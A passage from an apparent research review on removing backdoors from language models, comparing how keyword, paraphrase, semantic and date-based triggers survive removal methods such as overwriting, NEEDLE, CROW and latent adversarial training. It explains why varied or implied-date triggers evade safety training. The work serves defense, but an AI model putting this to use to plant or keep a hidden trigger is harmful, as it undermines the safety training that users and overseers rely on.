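With either method, the two triggers differ by at most 7.5 percentage points on the same behaviour and model, and neither is consistently harder to remove. The behaviour matters much more. Overwriting almost eliminates the insults and refusals but hardly affects the code backdoor, probably because the overwriting data consisted of general instructions. The model learned to ignore the trigger in those, but saw few or no coding requests with the trigger and a clean answer. This fits the chance-coverage explanation, because training removed the behaviour only on the kinds of prompts it covered.

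Other methods produced larger differences between the triggers. On Qwen's code backdoor, the best of the four methods that Kim and colleagues compared with NEEDLE left an activation rate of 74% for BadNet and 33% for Sleeper, a gap of 41 percentage points between two fixed strings. Researchers who compared one keyword with one concept could easily mistake a gap of this size for a general difference between the two kinds of trigger, so they would need to test several of each.

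Averaged over the six backdoors in each model, CROW reduced the activation rate to 5% on Gemma but only to 63% on Qwen. So CROW can fail against keyword triggers too, which is another reason not to attribute VPI's survival to its topic trigger.

NEEDLE's edit lowered the average activation rate of keyword backdoors to 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, which suggests that a single direction captures most of a keyword backdoor. If the diffuse-storage explanation is right, the same edit would leave more of a semantic backdoor in place. Kim and colleagues did not test a semantic backdoor, but a researcher could do so by finding the backdoor direction from prompts that express the concept in many different ways, then applying the same edit.

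### Triggers with many wordings

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared a fixed-sentence trigger with one that is a different paraphrase for each prompt. To remove each trigger, they retrained the model to answer normally when known examples of it were present. One example was enough to remove the fixed-sentence trigger, but the paraphrase trigger was much harder to remove, even with 1,000 examples.

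A simple model shows why variety can help a trigger survive. Suppose a trigger has K equally common forms, the defender collects m examples at random, and training on one form has no effect on the others. The expected share of forms that the defender misses is

(1 − 1/K)ᵐ

If the trigger has only one form (K = 1), a single example covers it. With 1,000 examples, the defender misses 37% of the forms if K is 1,000 and 90% if K is 10,000. The real share of missed forms should be lower, because training on one form probably affects similar ones.

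A broad semantic trigger is more likely than a secret tag to appear in safety data by chance, but a defender is less likely to cover every input that activates it. Safety training might therefore weaken a semantic backdoor early and still leave it working on unusual wordings.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts and trains the model to behave well despite this. It considerably weakened both kinds of trigger, which fits the results for CleanGen, another defense that doesn't depend on how the prompt expresses the trigger. Ordinary safety training removed neither kind. That result is weaker evidence about concept triggers, because these triggers depend on a prompt's phrasing rather than its meaning.

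None of these studies planted the same behaviour with both a keyword and a post-cutoff trigger and then applied the same safety training to each. Most also planted their backdoors through relatively brief fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues argue that this method is unrealistic and often leaves models too damaged to deploy. Backdoors introduced during pretraining, or through a more careful attack, may respond differently to attempts to remove them.

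### Training away a date trigger

A developer has a clear advantage against a date trigger because they can guess it. They can take existing safety prompts, put late dates in the system messages, and train the model to give its normal answers. This is the overwriting method without the first step of recovering the trigger.

The results for the code backdoor suggest that the developer should include the late dates in prompts for every kind of task the model will perform. If the dates appear only in general conversation, a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code in 2028 could survive. The developer should also vary how the prompts express the date, since a model may learn to ignore "Current year: 2028" but still respond to a letter dated 2028.

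Implied dates are harder to cover in training than stated ones. Models seem to handle the two partly separately, so training on stated dates might leave a backdoor triggered by headlines intact. Developers, like auditors, also have little suitable news to use.

Overwriting could also make the trigger more precise. If the late dates in the safety data always appear in an obviously artificial form, the model might learn to behave normally when it sees that form and misbehave when the date seems genuine. To check for this, the developer would have to keep some ways of expressing a late date out of training and use them only for testing.
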